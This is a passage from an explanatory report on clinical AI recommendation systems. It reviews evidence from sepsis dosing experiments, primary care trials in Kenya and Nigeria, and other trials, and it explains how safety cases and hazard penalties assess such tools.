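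This is easy to understand but can have the problems described in earlier sections. A hundred cases spread over 12 treatments average about eight per treatment, so a low death rate may be luck. Doctors also withdraw treatment from patients who are recovering, which makes less treatment look safe. Sivaraman and colleagues show a sample screen with a recommendation to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

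On the records of 6,928 other patients, the system's policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, by 2.97 points (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The researchers used weighted importance sampling, with +15 for a patient who left hospital alive, −15 for one who died, and small adjustments for changes in organ failure. If the whole gain came from survival, it would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is suspiciously large. The researchers then looked separately at complex cases, which they defined in four ways:

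| Complex cases | System's value minus doctors' value | Significantly worse than in other cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | −1.43 | Yes |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | Yes |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | No |
| High organ failure score | +2.37 | No |

In three of the four groups the system's advantage disappeared, and the doctors' treatment had a slightly higher estimated value. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the analysis does not prove that the system was worse than the doctors in complex cases. But its performance did drop in two of the groups, which the overall average hid. The high organ failure scores suggest that complexity, more than severity, caused the weaker performance. The average would be least reassuring for a patient like the man with pneumonia, whose lungs need less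 fluid while his circulation may need more.

### One recommendation, several options or a list to avoid

Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat up to six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's advice had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted the highest-rated options as optimal, and a case could have up to four optimal options.

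Each physician worked on one case without advice. On the others, the physician saw one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less direct formats to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
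|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). But no format led to significantly better or worse decisions than working without advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

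Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time with the system's advice and 47.1% of the time on their own, a gain of about nine percentage points that may be due to chance. The larger gap between 56.3% and the system's 31.8% does not measure how much physicians improved on the system, because physicians who ignored poor advice entirely would also have done better than the system.

Still, when physicians saw a single recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which is over-reliance. Physicians also showed what Sivaraman and colleagues call advice adaptation. When the advice was poor, they more often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid plan with one vasopressor instead of none. The share of such choices rose from 25.5% to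 38.8%, though this increase alone was not statistically significant. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

In one case, the proportion who chose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if it failed rose by 24 percentage points. The system could not have recommended this plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional. Similarly, if the man's doctor were advised to give 500 ml and lower his norepinephrine, she might give 250 ml, leave the norepinephrine alone and check him again in half an hour. A study that recorded only whether she followed the advice would count this as a rejection.

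Adapting poor advice seemed to help. Physicians who chose a treatment neighbouring the recommended one were far more likely to make an optimal choice than those who chose something further away. But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. Staying close to the advice may have helped only because the experts' preferred treatment happened to be next to the system's in those cases, and it might not help in others.

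A few physicians' comments support the idea that a disagreement made them reconsider. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these were in the group that saw a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw several options complained that the options conflicted, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do.

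When the system wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Lists also did badly in the radiology experiment described in the last section. Giving a doctor a longer list to read does not necessarily make her think more about the patient.

These results depend on the experts' opinions about which treatment was best, and no one knows whether patients would have lived longer with that treatment. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings were so far apart. Most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals and rated themselves experts in sepsis, so less specialised doctors might respond differently.

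### Why the results differ

The main experiments varied several conditions at once:

| Experiment | What was wrong with the advice | Physicians recorded their own decision first | Physicians saw patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | Extreme doses | Yes | No |
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | Subtle planted errors | Not required | No |
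| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless labels | No | Yes, after each decision |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Often not the best treatment | No | No |

Whether clinicians notice an error probably depends most on how obvious it is. Any intensive care doctor knows that a patient with high blood pressure does not need a large increase in vasopressor. A subtle diagnostic mistake takes more work to find, and a false label on a patient with an invented disease can be checked only by counting outcomes. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports more generally that the harder a system's output is to verify, the more people defer to it. This is a concern for fluid doses, which are especially hard to check.

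A doctor who writes down a dose before seeing the advice has something to compare it with. This may partly explain why physicians on the simulated ward did well. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a benefit from deciding first in a randomised experiment, but the participants were trainee teachers.

The evidence from doctors is less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers to diagnostic cases. Physicians who had not yet seen the AI's answers scored 75%. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points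 higher.

That trial did not test whether physicians resist wrong advice, because the AI was usually right and scored at least as well alone as the physicians did with its help. When advice is that good, sticking to a first answer lowers accuracy. Deciding before seeing the advice is more useful as protection against a system that makes serious mistakes, but a hospital often won't know in advance whether its system does.

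Physicians who decide first can also bias the AI's advice if it sees their decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. A doctor who tells the system what she thinks may have her own mistake repeated back to her as if it were an independent opinion. It would be safer to record her decision where the system can't read it.

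The experiment by Vinas and colleagues suggests that seeing outcomes is not enough to correct doctors' false belief in a system, at least when they have to tally the results in their heads. Hospitals could tally the results for them, for example with the accuracy figures for similar past cases described in the last section. They could not do this for sepsis doses, because there is no agreed right answer.

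None of the medical experiments above gave doctors wrong advice while randomly varying how much time they had. Physicians on the simulated ward could take as long as they liked, and those in Qazi's first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Doctors on a busy ward often have less time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on a computer when they were hurried, but their task was comparing photographs of faces.

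Time pressure weakens doctors' own judgement. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one, while language models' accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 67.5%. A hurried resident would therefore have more reason to follow a model's advice, but would be less able to catch its mistakes. On a real ward, she could examine the patient again or call a colleague. The next section describes how clinicians in Nigerian clinics filtered the advice.

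## Do patients do better when clinicians use these systems?

Most experiments on wrong advice scored clinicians' answers about written or simulated patients. Researchers have also tested recommenders in working clinics and hospitals, and some have followed the patients afterwards. How well a system appears to work depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

Suppose a language model checks a clinician's notes on a boy with a fever and a cough, and flags that his breathing rate is missing. She counts his breaths and records the number, and a doctor who later reviews her notes finds no error. Because the rate is normal, she also drops an antibiotic she had planned to prescribe. Her notes and her decision are both better, but the boy has a cold and would have recovered within a week anyway, so his health is no different.

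An AI system might lead to better notes, fewer errors in a reviewer's opinion, better decisions or better health, but evidence of one does not establish the next. Notes can improve without any change in treatment, and a reviewer may approve of a plan mainly because the clinician documented it well. Even better treatment may not show up in patients' health, especially in primary care, where most people get better.

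### AI Consult and its reviewers

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Each time an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern and opens a window the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

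*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a first month in which officers got used to it, the reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI Consult. Errors were still common, as the published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

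When two reviewers rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers did not know which officers had the tool, this disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that they saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a note did not mention the breathing rate, a reviewer could not tell whether the officer had not checked it or had checked it without writing it down.

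Language models also graded the visits and found a larger benefit, with GPT-4.1 counting 21.5% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest the benefit may have looked larger because a language model had already shaped the notes that GPT-4.1 graded.

Patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care. Patients who received a medicine that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

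OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for this study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

The next trial received money from the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. This design is called cluster randomisation because all of an officer's patients go into the same group.

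The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with about 1% of them. Physicians who did not know which group the patient was in then judged each reported event.

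Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards fewer failures with the tool.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with only two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

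| Clinic | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 600 | 18 (3%) | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 400 | 4 (1%) | 800 | 12 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 1,000 | 22 (2.2%) | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the combined results look worse because more of the tool's patients come from the clinic where failure is common. The same confounding made a helpful drug look harmful in the earlier example. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics and for some officers having more failures than others. The real data would follow this pattern only if failures were more common at the clinics where the tool had more patients.

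Neither figure shows a benefit. The raw one is slightly unfavourable, and the confidence interval around the adjusted one includes 1, so the odds of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

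Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, which is also too strong. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But with so few events, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.94. Later in the paper, they caution that finding no difference does not show the two kinds of care are equally safe.

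Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan more highly when the officer had AI Consult (odds ratios 1.74 and 1.71). The University of Birmingham's announcement of the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, treats these higher ratings as an improvement in decisions. But the decisions that the trial examined directly changed little. Among patients with a fever, officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42% with the tool and 46% without. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% without. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they do not rule out better decisions. The clearest change was in cost, with spending on antibiotics falling by about 15 US cents per patient while running the language model cost about 4 cents.

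Differences in how Penda introduced the tool may partly explain why the 2025 study looked more favourable than the later trial. After the first month of the 2025 study, Penda coached officers to act on red alerts and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, and the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would have made the two groups more alike.

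### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of physicians to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated 494 of them definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so and 40 neutral. It rated the other 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases, which leaves 716 unjustified. Even if those 716 include all 195 cases where the officer followed the advice fully, in the other 521 the officer followed it only partly or not at all. These officers seem to have erred more often by not fully following good advice than by accepting bad advice, which was the main worry in the laboratory. Some may have had reasons that the panel could not see, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

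Missing a good alert can have serious consequences. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

Red alerts also give no information about the problems the tool missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits in which AI Consult's final response on treatment was green, so officers could not rely on green to mean that the treatment was right.

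Officers did not reliably screen out harmful advice either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 2024, when the Kenyan clinics had an earlier version of the tool. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of them. Officers were not accepting advice indiscriminately, since they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits.

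### Physicians who saw the same patients in Nigeria

A reviewer who reads only the notes cannot know what the clinician failed to notice. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues therefore had physicians examine the same patients as the health workers they studied. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers questioned 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker then revised it.

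An on-site physician then examined the patient independently and decided on the treatment. Later the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. For ethical reasons, neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study could test decisions but not their effect on health. The main ratings cover 450 patients and exclude early cases, in which a software fault had always shown physicians the unassisted plan first.

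Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments. In 95% of visits, they reported that the comments helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. They found something wrong with about 64% of the original plans and about one percentage point fewer of the revised ones, a difference that could be chance. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often (by 2.5 percentage points) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

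Three academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 of these patients remotely, and they clearly preferred the revised plans:

| Ratings of the same 59 patients | Remote reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's comments | −15.8 points | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Original plans that risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
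| Change after the model's comments | −8.4 points | −6.5 points (not significant) |

The researchers picked these 59 cases because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The results therefore do not describe typical patients, but they show how much two sets of doctors can disagree about the same plans.

Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the remote reviewers valued this more than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the remote reviewers, who had more training, may have understood future risks better. Or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would succeed.

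As a check that did not depend on either group's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms and age or sex made them relevant. The model's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, of which only one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions matched the test results no better after the comments than before. The on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they failed to order tests for about as many cases of anaemia and urinary infection as the health workers did.

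The study also measured how well people filter a model's advice. The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each one with the on-site physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

The researchers had trained health workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. The workers rejected most of it, but the recommendations they followed were only slightly better than the ones they rejected. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer to the study's standard and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% were helpful by that standard, compared with the 53% expected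 if they had chosen at random.

Missing information accounted for part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's.

### Insulin, strokes and antidepressants

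Systems with narrower tasks have done better in trials. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that recommends the next day's insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The trial randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses from the system, which a physician reviewed each morning, or doses from specialists with more than ten years' experience. Over five days, patients' blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system's doses and 73.6% with the specialists' doses.

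This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the usual one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 6 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system met the standard for non-inferiority, but the trial did not show that it was better than the specialists. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommended doses, so the trial tested the system with very little human correction. That worked because the advice was good. Insulin dosing also suits this kind of system, because staff measure glucose several times a day, doctors broadly agree on the target, and the next dose can correct a small mistake. Doctors get no such feedback on fluid doses in sepsis. The trial also excluded patients with severe infections or severe kidney disease, and five days of good glucose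 readings do not show whether patients avoid the complications of diabetes years later.

The result does not apply to every product sold as AI for insulin. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, notes that these products range from programs that advise a doctor to devices that deliver insulin automatically.

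The strongest evidence that these systems improve patients' health comes from stroke care. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 77 Chinese hospitals to use a decision support system or continue usual care. The trial enrolled 21,603 patients whose strokes were caused by a blocked blood vessel. Within three months, patients at the hospitals with the system had fewer new vascular events, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease.

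The system analyses brain scans, suggests what caused the stroke and recommends treatment from guidelines, according to *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) reports that the trial tested all of this together and that staff knew which hospitals had the system. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the treatment advice. A system like this can help simply by making sure that patients get treatments doctors already recommend. The AI Clinician has the harder task of finding better doses where the guidelines leave the choice open.

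PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from the University of Oxford, helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant. It ranks the drugs using data from drug trials and health records, along with the patient's preferences, especially about side effects (*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*). *A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment* describes a trial with 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the UK. ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* reports that after eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% under usual care (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

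Symptoms of depression and anxiety were also milder in the PETRUSHKA group at 24 weeks, which matters because patients can stay on a drug without recovering. The symptom result is less certain, because only about half of the patients had an anxiety score by then, and those who dropped out may have fared differently. University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls this the first proof that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the conversation about side effects, and patients may stay on a drug longer because they helped to choose it.

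### Other settings, longer follow-up and newer models

Penda is an unusual place to test a recommender. It runs regular audits, and earlier computerised reminders and other efforts to improve quality had already raised its officers' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. AI Consult might help more in clinics with more room to improve, or it might help less, because many of them lack the electronic records and technical staff that Penda used to make it work. The Nigerian health workers were treating many patients outside their normal role, and said they would ordinarily have referred 77% of them to a physician.

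Fourteen days is long enough to see whether a fever goes away, but too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which prevents strokes and heart attacks over years. If the remote reviewers in Nigeria were right about those patients, a trial like the Kenyan one would miss much of the gain. Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing measures, but they are so rare in primary care that Agweyu and colleagues estimate a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

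Both AI Consult studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and these might catch more of the errors that AI Consult marked green. A better model alone would not solve the other problems. The panel considered 92% of the red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only a fifth of them in full. A model also cannot use a symptom that nobody has recorded. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026, so a clinic that installs a current model will usually be relying on a trial of an older one.

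## How is a recommender shown to be safe enough to use?

Hospitals often have to decide whether to use a recommender that no trial has tested in its current form. Even a recent trial would leave gaps, because trials measure average results and are usually too small to reveal rare dangers. In the UK, the nuclear, rail and defence industries must address a similar problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

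### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the risk from this system's vasopressor advice is under control in this intensive care unit", and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one. One might be that the system rarely recommends a sudden jump in dose, which could be checked by counting jumps in test records. Another might be that doctors will stop the jumps that remain, which could be checked with an experiment on a simulated ward. A critic who doubts the conclusion can then point to the step that fails.

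Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for the part of the case that concerns a machine learning model. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: the team works out how the model could contribute to harm and what it must do to prevent that.
2. Requirements: they turn each of these duties into something measurable, such as the highest acceptable rate of missed cancers.
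3. Data: they check that the training and test data suit the requirements.
4. Learning: they build the model and test it.
5. Verification: they check the finished model against each requirement.
6. Deployment: they connect the model to the rest of the system and test it again there.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The method takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so a team could follow every stage and still miss a danger that nobody listed at the start. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and say only that reinforcement learning may benefit too.

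### From a hazard to a test

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies these steps to a reinforcement learning model that, like the AI Clinician, chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant asked, for each step of treatment, what would happen if staff or software skipped it, did it when they should not, did it late or did it wrongly.

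The team listed six hazards for vasopressors, including a sudden change of dose. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. They found 19 possible causes, ranging from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts bad advice through automation bias. Five of the causes came from how engineers had built the model, such as missing inputs or a crude reward.

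The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". For the test, Jia and colleagues counted the patients who had at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. The original model did badly, so they gave it a new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty to its training loss:

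penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the size of larger ones.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden change (of 2,160) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The hazard analysis found a serious fault that an average score would have hidden, and the modification removed most of it. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, but the modified model's rate is still nearly three times the clinicians', and they had not said beforehand how close the two rates had to be.

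The test also misses many dangerous changes. The model chooses among five levels of vasopressor, and only a move between none and the highest level exceeds the test's threshold of 0.75. If the model recommended stopping norepinephrine at once for the man with pneumonia, from 0.35 to nothing, the test would not count that as sudden. The safety case covers only this one hazard in detail and leaves the other vasopressor hazards and those of fluid for later.

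### Four dangerous choices

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The system had no fixed rules to stop it making obviously dangerous choices, as two of the researchers explain in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). Specialists disagree about the best dose for a septic patient but agree more readily about some of the worst doses, so the team defined four hazards, covering too much and too little of each drug.

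Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds. All pressures are in mmHg.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
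| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Mean blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made the unsafe choice less often than clinicians did in hazards A, B and D. The difference in hazard C was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system, keeping the reward for survival but subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of the four unsafe choices. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the system's policy.

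| Who chose | Unsafe choices at 984,269 decision points | Reduction compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2%) | n/a |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 7% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% |

### How much safer is the retrained system?

The improvement is modest, since the retrained system still made almost 19,000 choices that its builders had defined as unsafe. The penalty discourages these choices but doesn't forbid them. On the original scale of −100 for death to +100 for survival, ignoring discounting, the system would still choose a dose with a 30-point penalty if it estimated that the dose would raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. A simple filter that hid doses matching the four definitions would bring the count to zero.

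Such a filter would be only as good as its definitions, which are disputed. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, though Festor and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their comparison of clinicians and the original system over a range of cut-offs. Central venous pressure is a bigger problem. The researchers call it a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the circulation, and used it because the records held nothing better.

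The clinicians may also have had good reasons that the data do not show. Hazard A accounts for about 70% of their unsafe choices, and these were more common in patients with low lactate and less organ failure. Doctors may have chosen to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them, and their doctors may have left low pressure untreated on purpose. In hazard B, a doctor may intend to keep blood pressure high after some kinds of bleeding around the brain. If many of these decisions were right, the count overstates how often the clinicians were unsafe, and the retraining penalised the system for copying good care.

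The count itself has problems. The total for clinicians comes from the data used to train the system, so the comparison is weak evidence about new patients. It also covers only situations that arose under the clinicians' care, and patients would face different ones if staff followed the system's advice. The clinicians' four figures add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two hazards, or one of the numbers may be a mistake.

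Festor and colleagues also used off-policy evaluation to check whether the penalties had made the system less effective. The estimated value of its policy fell from 99.5 to 90, which they describe as only slightly lower. But only the second figure includes the penalties in the reward. The original design allowed up to 18 decisions per patient. If 1.9% of those were unsafe, the penalties would take off about 10 points per patient (18 × 0.019 × 30), enough to explain the whole fall. Scoring both policies with the original reward would show whether estimated survival is lower under the new policy.

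Neither 99.5 nor 90 is a believable estimate of survival. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 90 would mean that about 95% did. The same method gave clinicians a value of 0, which would mean that half of their patients died, but 22.5% died in the data used to build the AI Clinician.

The man with pneumonia shows how little these four rules cover. His blood pressure of 95/60 corresponds to a mean of about 72, so he meets none of the four conditions, and 500 ml over four hours is only 125 ml an hour. The rules would allow this fluid even if it flooded his lungs. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with waterlogged or severely inflamed lungs among the hazards that a fully developed system should also address.

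### Barriers between a mistake and a patient

Safety engineers use a bow-tie diagram to show the safeguards that can keep a mistake from harming a patient. The hazard is in the middle, with its causes on the left and the possible harms on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop a cause from producing the hazard, or the hazard from doing harm. In Jia and colleagues' diagram for sudden dose changes, for example, a pump alarm warns of a kinked line, and nurses can refer a worrying dose back to the doctor.

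The AI Clinician project's barrier diagram rates the model's barrier at 0.881 and marks the clinician's as unknown. If 0.881 is the model's chance of avoiding the unsafe choice in a hazardous situation, it fails 0.119 of the time. The published counts give nearly the same figure, because the four conditions occurred about 158,000 times and the retrained system chose the unsafe option in 18,929 of them, or 12%. (Dividing 18,929 by the clinicians' 21,489 also gives 0.881, so the rating may instead be a comparison with clinicians.)

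The later experiment on a simulated ward suggests a number for the unknown barrier, since physicians there would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and let 17% through. Multiplying the two failure rates gives:

0.119 × 0.17 ≈ 0.02

On these figures, about 2% of hazardous situations would end with a patient getting an unsafe treatment that the system had recommended.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, mainly because the multiplication assumes that the two barriers fail independently, which they probably don't. In hazard A, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and a doctor who would have withheld treatment anyway has no reason to reject a system's recommendation to withhold it. If doctors let through half of the system's unsafe choices instead of 17%, the result would be 6%.

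The 83% is also probably too high for a busy ward, because it comes from extreme doses and physicians under no time pressure. The 2% leaves out unsafe treatments that doctors choose after rejecting safe advice. To get a real figure, a hospital would have to measure how often its own staff stop the kinds of mistakes its system makes.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which reports the ward experiment, also suggests that a safety case might include the condition that junior physicians use some tools only when they have access to senior advice.

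### Safety cases for language models

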